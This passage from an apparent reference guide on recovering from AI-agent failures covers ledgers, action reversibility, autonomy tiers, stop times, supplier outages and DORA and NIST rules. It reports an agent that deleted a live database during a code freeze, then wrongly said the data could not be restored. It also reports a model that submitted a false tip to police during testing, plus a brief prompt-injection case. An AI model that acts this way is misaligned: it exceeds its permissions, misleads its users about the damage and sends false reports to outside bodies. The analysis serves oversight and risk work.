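The last row, which explains the paper's title, shows the results with reconciliation switched off. The runtime still produced no duplicates in 200 trials, because the key and the ledger remained. But after all 100 crashes that followed an action, it could not determine whether the action had happened. The retailer in that position would not pay anyone twice, but it would not know who had been paid. A vendor that answers "our requests are idempotent" has therefore addressed duplicates but not the rest of the recovery question.

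An action counted as orphaned if it took effect without a final ledger entry, so removing the part that writes those entries was bound to raise the count. The drop in successful recoveries from 300 to 200 is better evidence that the ledger helps. But Xu removed four related functions together, so the study can't show which of them matters most.

The lost-reply row is closest to the refund problem. Xu could not confirm from the original trials that the fault had occurred, and so ran this test separately with extra logging. In the simpler set-ups, every alert and ticket update happened twice, but no status change did. The receiving system accepted a status change only if the case still had its old status, so it rejected the second request.

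A payment company that refuses to refund more than the customer paid would give the retailer similar protection. It would reject a second $120 refund on a $120 order. But it would allow two $120 refunds on a $300 order, because they total only $240.

### What the protection costs, and what the study leaves untested

The full runtime handled 42 actions per second on Linux and 3 on Windows, about one-seventh as many as the simplest set-up (319 and 21). Three actions per second is 10,800 an hour, far more than the number of refunds most retailers pay in that time. The slowdown would matter more for an agent that makes thousands of small changes, and a vendor might switch the protections off to make such a product feel faster. Checking authorisation alone blocked all 100 unauthorised actions with no measurable loss of speed.

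Stricter record-keeping also made the runtime stop more often. When Xu injected errors into the step that saves evidence, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved, because the runtime would not mark an action complete without proof. That may be right for refunds but too cautious for support tickets. Xu says designers should make this policy choice explicit, and a buyer could reasonably ask which choice the vendor made.

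The zeros in the table show that the mechanisms can work together, but not how often a commercial product would fail. Xu tested one implementation on single machines, and the receiving system was a small database that Xu had built to honour the keys. The 7,513 trials reused the same 24 cases, so they amount to far fewer than 7,513 independent tests, and the matching results on Windows and Linux show only that one program behaved consistently on two computers. No model ran during the trials, so they didn't test how an agent would react to being told that a refund's status was unknown. The earlier experiments on fabricated answers give some reason to worry about that.

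### Twelve classes of action, by reversibility

Few buyers need a ledger for an agent that only searches a policy manual. In the paper led by the benchmarking consortium MLCommons, Hsu and colleagues sort agents' actions into twelve classes by how reversible and how consequential they are.

| Class | Examples | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read or retrieve | Query transactions, search a policy | Not applicable |
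| A2 Analyse or compute | Score, simulate | Not applicable |
| A3 Draft for a person | Emails, memos, code | Fully reversible |
| A4 Recommend or route | Escalations, priorities | Fully reversible |
| A5 Write internally | Case notes, tickets | Reversible |
| A6 Submit or commit internally | Close a case, merge code | Semi-reversible |
| A7 Communicate externally | Notify a customer, publish | Hard to reverse |
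| A8 Transact within bounds | Block a card, trade within a cancellation window | Partially reversible |
| A9 Move funds | Execute a payment | Irreversible |
| A10 File with a regulator | Suspicious-activity report | Irreversible, with legal effect |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions, deploy to production | Irreversible and risk-amplifying |
| A12 Delegate | Create sub-agents, grant credentials | Amplifying |

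In one conversation about a missing parcel, the refund agent goes through five of these. It reads the order (A1), applies the refund rules (A2), pays (A9), marks the order as refunded (A5) and writes to the customer (A7). A vendor's evidence that it can restore the order database covers only the A5 step.

The actions in Xu's study were alerts, tickets and case statuses, which belong around A5 and A6. The same mechanisms should work for payments, but mistakes there cost more, and the vendor doesn't control the payment company's system. Results from coding agents have a similar limit, because programmers keep old versions of everything and can usually go back. Jarmak reports that Tang and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 real coding sessions and found that 90.5 per cent of the episodes in which the agent departed from what the user wanted wasted effort and damaged trust but did no irreversible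 harm. They could count only problems that users visibly corrected.

A deployment's design can change an action's class. An agent that pays immediately is moving funds (A9). If the agent holds every payment for a day, as Vendor B's did in the earlier example, staff can cancel a mistake before any money leaves, and the action looks more like a bounded transaction (A8).

Human approval doesn't change the class in the same way. Hsu and colleagues argue that, judged by actions alone, a fully autonomous agent that can only read is less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. They also warn that a reviewer who assesses each agent separately can miss what a group of agents does together. For example, one agent may look up an account, a second prepare a payment and a third submit it.

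The table is a starting point for a review, and some entries need care. Reading counts as having nothing to reverse only because the paper excludes data leaks, and nobody can make a leaked customer list secret again. Deleting a live database doesn't clearly fit anywhere in the table. Whether anyone can reverse it depends on the backups, as a customer of the coding service Replit discovered in 2025.

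### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit, whose agent writes and runs code. He posted publicly that the agent had deleted his live database during a code freeze, when he had told it to change nothing. The agent then told him that a rollback could not bring the data back. Lemkin tried one anyway and reported that it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He said the company had backups and a one-click restore, and had begun to separate development databases from live ones.

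The agent was wrong about whether the data could be restored, which was what the customer most needed to know. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have rebuilt by hand data that he could restore in minutes. Unless an agent has checked the backup system, its statement about whether its damage is reversible is a guess. Confidently promising a backup that doesn't exist would be a worse mistake.

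The code freeze was an instruction to the agent, which still had permission to delete the data. Masad's remedy, separate databases, restricts those permissions. Jarmak argues more generally that a prohibition in a prompt does not isolate anything, and recommends testing that the agent's ordinary login fails when it attempts the forbidden action and that the login for approved repairs can do the repair but nothing destructive beyond it.

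Rollback worked for Lemkin because the damage was to stored data and a good copy had survived. Jarmak discusses a database incident in which no good copy survived. A single path of access led to both the live data and the backups, although the architecture diagram showed them as separate. Jarmak's rule is that no credential the agent can reach, directly or through another service, should be able to delete or rewrite a backup or shorten how long it is kept. One-click restore shows only that a vendor has a recovery function. To learn whether the backups would survive the agent, someone has to try deleting them with the agent's own access.

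### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

A year later, on the night of 18 July 2026, an agent did something that no backup could have reversed. Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. It wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

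Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police, who had not known about the tip until then, called the delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes how they then found the entry in the website's records and confirmed that it had been marked as spam and had never reached them. In effect, the police did the reconciliation, on a system that Anthropic could not search.

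Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases like this one, in which Claude submitted a sensitive form it should not have, as one of four categories of unintended action. The company judges that the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. That seems right for the false tip, but because the police website marked it as spam, and officials did not explain why. If the tip had reached a detective, the only compensating action available would have been a retraction 81 days later, which could not have restored the hours spent on a false lead.

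Nothing timed out in this incident. The form went through once, as the agent intended, so idempotency would have made no difference, and a reconciliation check that tested only whether the action had taken effect would have passed. A ledger could have helped if someone had been reading it. A rule could easily flag, on the same day, an entry for a message to an outside organisation (A7) made during a test that had no need to contact anyone. Fortune quotes Anthropic as saying that it is modifying its training to make such behaviour less likely. That may reduce the number of false tips, but it would not help anyone find them sooner, and one took 72 days to find.

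## Falling back to a person, a safe state or another supplier

After the retailer stops an agent that pays refunds twice, its customers are still waiting for their money. The retailer can fall back to a person, a safe state or another supplier, but each of these can fail.

- A person takes over the work. This fails when too few trained staff are on shift, or when they can't see what the agent has already done.
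- The agent stops in a safe state, meaning a defined condition, such as halted with no action pending, in which it does no further harm. This fails when the agent stops halfway through an action or when stopping is itself harmful. A safe state also leaves the work undone, so it only buys time.
- Another supplier's model takes over. This fails when both suppliers depend on the same broken part, or when the replacement behaves differently from the model the vendor tested.

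### Five autonomy tiers and the fallback each assumes

Hsu and colleagues sort deployments into tiers by how much the agent does alone and by who or what takes over when it can't continue. They adapted the tiers from the levels engineers use for automated driving. The right-hand column shows how the tiers apply to the refund agent.

| Tier | What the agent does | Fallback | The refund agent at this tier |
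|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests; a person does the task | None needed, because the person is the operator | Summarises the order history for staff |
| T1 | Helps with single actions, each started by a person | The person, continuously | Drafts a reply when asked; staff edit and send it |
| T2 | Carries out a multi-step task, but a person approves every material action | The person, continuously | Prepares a $120 refund and waits for approval |
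| T3 | Handles the whole task within limits and asks for help when uncertain or when a defined trigger occurs | The person, on request, after a handover | Pays up to $200 alone and refers repeat claimants to staff |
| T4 | Acts within limits that software enforces, with no approval at the time | The system, into a defined and tested safe state | Pays alone; if something breaks, halts and notifies staff afterwards |

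The retailer's agent, as described so far, is at T3. A sixth status, U for "unprofiled", applies when nobody has specified the agent's limits or its fallback. Hsu and colleagues say the institution should then fix the problem, suspend the agent or formally accept a high risk. The buyer can't rely on the vendor's own label for the tier, because the tier also depends on the buyer's settings and staff.

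Hsu and colleagues argue that a more autonomous T4 deployment with a tested safe state may be safer than a T3 deployment whose human fallback is unreliable. Their T4 example is a model that approves or declines card payments within milliseconds, too fast for anyone to step in. Choosing a safe state for that model is hard, because declining every payment strands customers and approving every payment lets fraud through. A simpler system might do better, such as a fixed rule that approves small purchases at shops the customer has used before.

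### Why a click on "approve" may not be a fallback

A cautious retailer might move its agent down to T2 by having an employee approve each refund. At 45 refunds an hour, that employee sees 360 proposals in an eight-hour day, nearly all of them correct. If she approves each one in four seconds, she can't be reading the order history. Wrong refunds will still go out, but they will be logged as authorised by her.

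Hsu and colleagues cite decades of research on supervisors of industrial automation, on complacency, and on drivers asked to take over from an automated car. This research shows that people who monitor a competent system become slow and disengaged. They therefore classify a deployment by its approval log. A deployment counts as T2 only if reviewers take time over proposals, sometimes edit them and sometimes reject them. If reviewers accept everything by reflex, it counts as T3, whatever its settings.

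A T3 rating may be too generous. A T3 agent is designed to ask for help at particular moments, but an agent built for approval at every step may have no such triggers, because its designers relied on the reviewer. If the reviewer isn't reading, the agent has no working human fallback, and U seems a better description.

A low rejection rate could reflect either a good agent or an inattentive reviewer. When an agent is right 99 per cent of the time, even a careful reviewer rejects only about one proposal in a hundred. To tell the two apart, testers insert wrong proposals, such as a refund for a parcel that the courier delivered, and block the payment whatever the reviewer decides. Because they know how many errors they planted, they can calculate the share that the reviewer caught.

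A small test gives only a rough estimate of how many errors a reviewer catches. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the measured catch rate is 60 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be between 39 and 78 per cent. Reviewers who know a test is under way will probably look harder than usual.

### What testers can measure at a handover

At T3, nobody watches the agent until it asks for help. Hsu and colleagues say the risk lies in the handover, and they list six things to measure.

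| Measure | Question about the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Trigger accuracy | Does the agent refer the customers it should, and only those? |
| Time to acknowledge | How long before an employee opens the case? |
| Time to competent control | How long before the employee knows enough to decide correctly? |
| Information passed on | Does the case show the order, the earlier claims and any payment request still in flight? |
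| State preserved | Are the agent's half-finished steps still on record? |
| Actions during the delay | Did the agent pay or promise anything while it waited? |

The two times can differ greatly. An employee may open a case within 30 seconds but need nine minutes to discover that the agent has already sent a payment request. If she never discovers it and pays by hand, the fallback creates a duplicate refund. A vendor that reports only the time to acknowledge omits the more important figure.

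Testing the handover with one case and an employee who is waiting for it also shows little about how staff would cope with an outage, when every case arrives at once. If each refund takes six minutes and 45 requests arrive an hour, two people can clear only 20 of them, so the backlog grows by 25 an hour. After 6 hours and 42 minutes, the length of one OpenAI outage in July 2026, it would be about 170.

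### How quickly an agent stops

A buyer can measure how quickly an agent stops as the time between the order to halt and the agent's last effect. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the steps. Monitoring software sends the job's identifier to the control system. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software checks the job's permission and refuses the request. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from stored copies of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to shorten it. If the control system fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses every request until service returns.

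The 35-second stop time applies to OpenAI's own research jobs, not to its customers' products. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, separates safeguards for research from those for internal and external deployment, and the figure belongs to the research stage. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI says its public services run on a different architecture with their own shutdown procedures. A vendor that builds a refund agent on an OpenAI model therefore can't present 35 seconds as its own stop time.

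Any stop time also needs a defined end point. Blocking new output doesn't stop a refund request that the agent sent a second earlier, or twenty more in a queue. The retailer should care about when the last payment leaves and when someone has accounted for every outstanding request, because the agent isn't in a safe state until then.

How much the stop time matters depends on the agent's speed:

actions taken during a failure ≈ actions per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to decide + minutes to stop)

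At 45 refunds an hour, the agent pays about 98 refunds if staff take two hours to notice a fault and ten minutes to decide, and the stop takes 35 seconds. It pays fewer than one of those in the last 35 seconds, so the retailer would gain far more by noticing the fault sooner than by stopping the agent faster. But an agent that changes 42 records a second, the rate that Xu's full runtime reached on Linux, could make 1,470 changes in 35 seconds.

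### When the upstream model goes down

The retailer's vendor built its agent on another company's model, so the retailer depends on a supplier with which it may have no contract. Outages are the most visible risk. On 10 June 2025, a routine operating-system update cut some of OpenAI's servers off from the network. OpenAI's status page (2025) shows a first notice at 06:36 UTC and full recovery at 22:00, more than 15 hours later. Nearly six hours passed before the company posted that it had identified the cause. The service that other companies' software uses to call the models fell to 75 per cent availability and took about 13 hours to recover fully. OpenAI says in its write-up that recovery was slower because it lacked emergency tools to restore the network connections quickly.

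The outage of 23 July 2026 began at an infrastructure provider, whose maintenance system wrongly removed network routes. OpenAI (2026) reports that the disruption lasted from 7:44 a.m. to 2:26 p.m. Pacific time. Service had started to recover by 11:16, but the provider's automatic defences against floods of malicious traffic then cut connections again. An agent that resumed work after its first successful reply could have failed again. Two days later, an incompatible configuration update caused interruptions of 51 and 34 minutes, according to a separate report (OpenAI, 2026).

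Status pages are slow to report short outages. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude models* (2026) records a 35-minute outage on 4 February 2026, with the first notice 19 minutes after it began. A retailer that relied on that page would have been unaware of the outage for more than half its duration. OpenAI warns that its published availability figures are totals across all models, customer tiers and error types, and that an individual customer's availability may differ.

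### Version changes, retirement and legal exclusion

A buyer can also lose the model it tested while every server is running. In a forced version change, the provider moves customers to a newer model, perhaps under the same name, and earlier test evidence may no longer apply. When a provider retires a model, it switches that model off permanently, so recovery depends on how much notice the provider gives. The vendor needs part of that time to adapt its product. If the provider gives 60 days' notice and the vendor takes 45, the retailer has 15 days left to test the result.

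A government can exclude a supplier with less warning. In February 2026 the US government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports that an appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The ruling allows the Pentagon to keep removing Claude from its systems and to bar its use for Defense Department work. A federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different rule was unlawful.

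The restrictions also apply to defence contractors that use Claude for Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). A contractor that never bought anything from Anthropic could still be affected if one of its software vendors had built on Claude. None of this would register as downtime, because Claude kept running. The Pentagon was still removing the models seven months after the dispute began, which suggests that replacement is slow, although the litigation may explain some of the delay.

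TechRadar's *AI vendor dependency is becoming a resilience risk*, an opinion piece from August 2026, describes other organisations that lost access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models seemingly overnight, in an episode involving export controls. The writer works for a company that sells support services, and doesn't say how many organisations lost access or for how long. But the piece is right that a vendor contract can't guarantee access, since a vendor can't promise to defy its government.

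### Whether a second model is a ready substitute

Vendors can reasonably say they can switch models. Connecting a program to another provider may take little work, and some evidence suggests that strong models are interchangeable under the right conditions. In Gupta's GitLab tests, for example, models from OpenAI and Anthropic recovered equally well behind the same control layer.

However, much of an agent lies outside such a layer. Its developers write prompts, tool descriptions and error messages, then adjust them until the first model behaves well. That tuning can transfer poorly even between two models from one company. Xu and Wu found that a change to one error message hurt GPT-6 Astra far more than GPT-5.5. A vendor that had tuned its messages on GPT-5.5 could have lost most of its recoveries by switching to the newer model.

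A safeguard that helps one model can also harm another's results. The Carnegie Mellon monitor helped the four models overall but made Claude Haiku 4.5 lose some of its correct answers. Based on the same study, a company that replaced DeepSeek-V4 with Haiku would have kept a similar score but more than tripled its fabrications. These experiments compared models side by side, so they may miss problems that arise when a live service switches between them. They still show that a similar task score doesn't make a second model ready to take over.

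A backup model may fail at the same time as the main one. In July 2026, ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and OpenAI's API all had problems at the same time, so a second OpenAI model might not have helped. Another company's model might also have failed if it ran on the same infrastructure provider. The second provider may also lack capacity if many customers switch to it at once.

The retailer could give the backup model less authority than the primary one. During an outage, a backup that nobody has tested on payments could look up orders and prepare refunds, while staff check and pay them. That would turn a T3 deployment into a T2 one for a few hours, and it might shorten the six minutes staff need for each case. The retailer would still need to test the backup on reading orders and have enough staff to check its work properly.

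### What the Digital Operational Resilience Act requires

EU law requires financial firms to plan for losing a supplier. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, Regulation 2022/2554, has applied since 17 January 2025 to banks, insurers, payment institutions and many other financial firms. It covers digital services in general and has no separate rules for AI agents. A model that a bank rents over the internet would normally count as such a service.

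Article 28 requires exit strategies for services that support critical or important functions. A firm must be able to leave the contract without disrupting its business, falling short of its regulatory duties or harming the service its clients receive. It has to identify alternatives and write transition plans for moving the service and its data to another provider or in-house. The exit plans must be documented, "sufficiently tested" and reviewed periodically. Under Article 30, contracts for these functions must also include an adequate transition period, during which the supplier keeps providing the service.

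Article 11 requires firms to test their continuity, response and recovery plans at least once a year, and again after any substantive change to systems that support critical or important functions. All but the smallest firms must include cyber-attacks and switchovers to backup capacity in those tests. Article 12 requires firms recovering from an incident to check and reconcile their data to protect its integrity.

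These rules reach evidence grade 2 because firms must test their plans as well as write them. They don't reach grade 3 because the articles don't set a measure of how well a replacement must perform, and what counts as sufficient testing depends on the firm's size and risk. A bank could show that it can move its data to a second provider without learning how often that provider's model makes up answers.

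If a bank treats a new model version as a substantive change and the agent supports an important function, the bank must test again each time the provider replaces the model. If it treats the new version as a routine update, it might wait until the next annual test.

The transition period in Article 30 helps when a supplier ends a contract or retires a model. It does not help during an outage, and it helps little when a government bans the supplier, because the supplier may no longer be allowed to provide the service. An exit plan that assumes several months of cooperation leaves outages and bans untested.

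## What the NIST frameworks ask about recovery

The Digital Operational Resilience Act binds financial firms in the EU. Buyers it doesn't cover may have only voluntary guidance, and the best-known example in the United States is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The framework mentions recovery in several passages. Most require only that a plan or process exists, though one comes close to requiring test results.

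### Four functions and 72 outcomes

NIST released version 1.0 of the framework in January 2023 and divided the work of managing AI risk into four functions. For the refund agent they might look like this:

- Govern: the retailer decides who answers for the agent and how much loss it will tolerate.
- Map: it writes down what the agent may do, which outside systems it depends on, and who loses money if it fails.
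- Measure: it tests the agent before launch and monitors it afterwards.
- Manage: it decides what to do about the risks it has found, including how to respond to incidents and recover from them.

The functions are divided into categories and then into 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes an outcome in a sentence or two, such as "mechanisms are in place", but doesn't specify how an organisation should achieve it or how anyone else could verify it. A companion Playbook suggests actions, which are also voluntary. Because NIST lets organisations choose among the outcomes, a vendor can truthfully say it uses the framework even if it has skipped every outcome about failure.

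### Six outcomes that bear on recovery

The table gives each outcome an evidence grade, where 1 asks only for a plan and 3 for measured results under stated faults.

| Outcome | What should be true | Recovery steps | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 6.2 | Contingency processes exist for failures in high-risk third-party data or AI systems | Fall back | 1 |
| MEASURE 2.6 | Someone has demonstrated that the system is safe, and it can fail safely; metrics cover monitoring and response times | Notice, stop | 2 |
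| MANAGE 2.3 | Staff follow procedures to respond to and recover from a previously unknown risk | Any step after noticing | 1 |
| MANAGE 2.4 | Staff can replace, disengage or switch off a system whose results don't fit its intended use | Stop, fall back | 1 |
| MANAGE 4.1 | A monitoring plan is in operation and includes incident response, recovery and change management | Notice; the others in name only | 1 |
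| MANAGE 4.3 | Staff report incidents and errors, and follow and document the process for recovering from them | Any step after noticing | 2 |

GOVERN 6.2 is the outcome closest to a vendor assessment. The retailer could apply it to the refund agent, and the vendor to the underlying model. A written plan for staff to process refunds by hand would satisfy it, even if no one on shift has ever done so. It also covers only systems "deemed to be high-risk", and the organisation decides which systems those are.

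MEASURE 2.6 is the strongest of the six. It concerns the system "to be deployed", so testing a different product would not satisfy it, and it includes response times for failures among the things to measure. MEASURE 2.3 adds that organisations should demonstrate performance under conditions similar to those of deployment. Together, the two outcomes cover most of what grade 3 requires.

The NIST frameworks do not list which faults to test. A vendor could show its agent halting cleanly when someone switches off the order database, and never test what happens when the database returns 20 orders out of 46. NIST singles out systems that operate beyond their "knowledge limits", which fits a medical model given a kind of scan that was not in its training data. An agent with an incomplete order history has no comparable sign that anything is unusual. NIST's sentence is also slightly ambiguous. It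 says that the system "is demonstrated to be safe" and that "it can fail safely", so a vendor could argue that it only has to demonstrate the first.

Under MANAGE 2.3, staff follow procedures when they identify a new risk. MANAGE 4.3 is similar but also calls for them to document the process, so a buyer can ask for the record. That record would show how the vendor handled a real failure, which may be more informative than a rehearsal. But it will be empty if the vendor has had no incidents or has noticed none, and the buyer can't tell which is true.

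MANAGE 2.4 covers shutting down AI systems whose performance or outcomes are "inconsistent with intended use". It therefore applies to an agent that runs all week while rejecting valid claims, a failure that uptime figures miss. It sets no limit on how long the shutdown may take, and it doesn't mention requests already in progress.

None of the six mentions the repair step. "Recover from" could include finding the customers who received two refunds and correcting their records, but a vendor could also use the phrase when it had only restored its server and closed the ticket.

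A buyer can also use MEASURE 1.1, although it doesn't mention recovery. Under this outcome, organisations document the risks they will not or cannot measure. A vendor that follows it and has never tested how its system handles a lost payment reply should have documented that gap, and the buyer can ask to see the list.

### Recovery in the Generative AI Profile

A profile adapts the framework to a particular technology or industry. NIST published one for generative AI, AI 600-1, in July 2024. It attaches suggested actions to the framework's outcomes, and the actions are more concrete than the outcomes. The website myctrl.tools, which reproduces control catalogues, lists seven actions under GOVERN 6.2.

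| Action | What it suggests | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| GV-6.2-003 | Write response plans for incidents in third-party systems and rehearse them regularly | 2 |
| GV-6.2-005 | Have policies for redundant copies of data and model weights | 1 |
| GV-6.2-006 | Have policies for testing fallbacks, which may include manual processing | 1 |
| MS-2.6-005 | Verify that the system can recover from and repair errors when monitoring detects security anomalies, threats and impacts | 2 |
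| MG-2.3-001 | Develop and update incident response and recovery plans | 1 |
| MG-4.2-002 | Practise the response plans for inappropriate or harmful content | 2 |
| MG-4.3-001 | Check after each incident that response and recovery processes worked | 2 |

GV-6.2-006 gets a grade of 1 because a vendor can satisfy its wording with a policy about testing. A vendor that follows its policy will also have test records, which are grade 2 evidence, so the buyer should ask for the latest record instead of the policy.

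The profile improves on the 2023 text. It explicitly includes rehearsal, and MG-4.3-001 requires someone to ask both whether the recovery took place and whether it worked. The profile is weaker for a buyer of agents because NIST wrote it mainly about systems that generate content. The drills in MG-4.2-002 are for a model that produces something offensive or dangerous, so a company could run them every quarter and never practise recovering money. MS-2.6-005 does mention repair, but monitoring software may not flag a duplicate refund as a security anomaly if the agent that issued it had valid credentials.

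### The Recover function in the draft Cyber AI Profile

NIST also has a Cybersecurity Framework, now in version 2.0, which many security teams already use. It has six functions, the last of which is Recover. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, December 2025) is a preliminary draft that applies all six to AI. According to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, the draft adds AI considerations, references and suggested priorities to each function, but gives no specific instructions for reaching the outcomes.

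The underlying Recover outcomes set out a fairly strict sequence. Staff carry out the recovery part of the incident plan, check that backups are intact before using them, check the restored systems, and confirm that normal service has returned. They then declare the recovery over based on set criteria and complete the documentation. Like MANAGE 4.3, these outcomes earn grade 2 because a completed recovery leaves a record. Drills fall under a different function, Identify, so a buyer who reads only the Recover answers may not learn whether the vendor runs any.

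These outcomes all concern restoring the organisation's own systems. In the earlier server-crash example, the vendor's engineers could have met them as written by checking the backup, confirming that the restored database was identical to it and that the service was running, and signing the paperwork. The database would still have lacked the 30 latest refunds, and some of the customers already refunded could have been paid again.

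### Whether a double refund counts as an incident

A vendor's duty to respond, report and keep records usually begins when an event meets the definition of an incident. NIST now has two definitions that could apply to an agent, and neither fits a double refund well.

The newer guidance is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published in October 2026. Its title follows President Trump's order of 29 September 2026 that federal agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. The guidance defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures its operator has set.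 A near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming an incident but did not become one.

The older definition, of a cybersecurity incident, covers events that endanger information or systems "without lawful authority", or that break laws or security policies. The agencies explain that an AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas the system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident, though one event can be both.

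| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| The refund agent loses a reply and pays the same customer twice | Probably not: it was told to pay refunds and stayed within its limit | Probably not: it had authority to pay |
| A customer hides instructions in a message and the agent obeys them | No: the agencies treat the action as instructed | Probably |
| An agent testing web pages sends a false tip to the police | Probably, if sending it broke an implicit limit and counts as significant | Possibly, if it broke the website's terms of use |

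These are this reference's readings, and a lawyer could dispute several of them. In particular, the agencies list unauthorised financial transactions as an example of a control incident. A retailer might argue that this includes the second refund because nobody authorised it, although the agent's permissions allowed it. If a contract requires the vendor to report "incidents" and uses either definition, the vendor could refund hundreds of customers twice without having to report it. The 2023 framework covers this better, because MANAGE 4.3 includes both "incidents and errors".

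People in the industry have raised the wider problem with NIST. In May 2026 the agency held a workshop on incident management with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on the resulting report, describes a scope that includes harm from malfunctions and unintended actions as well as attacks, which would include the double refund. It lists future work, including updating NIST's incident response guidelines, improving monitoring and evidence collection, and clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users. With the refund agent, the model developer, the vendor and the retailer could each assume that another was comparing the payment records.

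In an earlier report, NIST (2026) also recorded repeated calls for more guidance, including on incident monitoring. The report drew on three workshops and a literature review about monitoring AI after deployment.

The October practices also recommend that organisations run drills covering detection, response, recovery and reporting, set severity criteria in advance, and build ways to block or terminate an agent quickly (grade 2). The only practice under the Recover heading is to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work, which corresponds to the last of the five recovery steps. NIST, NSA and CISA wrote the document mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and say only that some practices may apply to those who deploy them. A retailer can use the drills, but it can't assume that its vendor thinks the document applies to it.

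### What NIST was still drafting in late 2026

| Work | Position | What it offers on recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Revision of the AI Risk Management Framework | Under way; version 1.0 still current | No announced change |
| Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft; NIST is reviewing comments | The Recover function |
| Critical-infrastructure profile | Concept note only | Graceful degradation and fail-safe operation, as aims |
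| AI Agent Standards Initiative | Running since February 2026 | Reliability, as a motive |

A vendor that claims alignment with "AI RMF 2.0" is citing a framework that NIST has not published. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists version 1.0 and notes that the agency is revising it. The public instructions for the revision have little to do with failure. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of the six recovery outcomes mentions these topics, so the outcomes may well survive unchanged, though NIST could strengthen them on its own initiative.

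NIST accepted comments on the draft Cyber AI Profile until 30 January 2026 and held three online working sessions on it in April and May. NIST now calls it the *Cyber SI Profile* on its project page. If a buyer sees that name in a questionnaire, it refers to the same draft.

The critical-infrastructure profile could be the most useful of the four for this subject. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced it in April for operators of services such as power and water, to help them communicate their requirements to developers and suppliers. The note lists needs including fail-safe operation, rigorous testing and graceful degradation, which means losing some function in a controlled way when a part fails. One example is an AI system that degrades "gracefully and transparently" and alerts human supervisors as it does so. Requiring transparency would rule out the refund agent's behaviour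 when it had only a partial order history and carried on as if nothing was missing.

In the note, NIST also promises "measurable steps", but it lists no outcomes to grade yet. NIST has opened a mailing list and announced a discussion channel, but has given no date for a draft.

NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* doesn't mention recovery, though it warns that a lack of confidence in agents' reliability could hold back adoption. It sets out three lines of work: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research into agent security and identity. The initiative's first requests for public comment were about security and identity. NIST was still developing the identity work in October 2026, when Booth (2026) added *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, the second post in a series on how agents identify themselves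 and gain permissions.

Work on agent identity helps a little with recovery. If every agent has its own login, staff can revoke one agent's permissions without stopping the others and list what that agent did. They still need a way to find out which of its actions took effect and to correct the wrong ones.

### The case against a framework without thresholds

Critics object that the framework sets no metric or threshold. MEASURE 2.6 says that a system should fail safely, but not how often, under what conditions or how quickly. A vendor that has run 3,000 fault tests and one that has only discussed failure in a meeting can both report that they meet it.

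The usual reply is that NIST meant users to fill in the framework for each use. NIST's roadmap describes the framework as "non-sector specific, and use-case agnostic", and under one of the map outcomes, each organisation determines its own risk tolerance. There is a good argument for this, since any single number would be too strict for a retailer or dangerously loose for a hospital. The retailer might accept one double refund in a hundred lost replies because it can write off $120, but the hospital could not accept one failure in a hundred from an AI-controlled ventilator.

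That reply works for thresholds but not for metrics. NIST could define a metric and let each organisation choose the acceptable value, as its contingency planning guide does with the recovery time objective. For agents, the metric might be the share of interrupted actions that end up duplicated, lost or unresolved, reported with the fault that caused the interruption. Buyers could then compare vendors' answers even if they set different limits.

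Sector adaptations can supply details the framework leaves open. The US Treasury published a version for financial services in February 2026. But SR 26-2, issued by US bank supervisors in April 2026, leaves generative and agentic AI outside model risk guidance, which describes how banks should validate and monitor the models they use for decisions such as lending. A bank that buys a refund agent therefore can't use that guidance to set tests or limits for the agent, though general guidance on third-party risk would still cover the bank's relationship with the vendor.

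For most other buyers, the filling in is their own job. The retailer could complete MEASURE 2.6 for the refund agent like this:

- Fault: the payment company pays, but its reply never arrives.
- Configuration: the retailer's own model version, tools and permissions.
- Metric: the share of these cases in which the customer receives two refunds.
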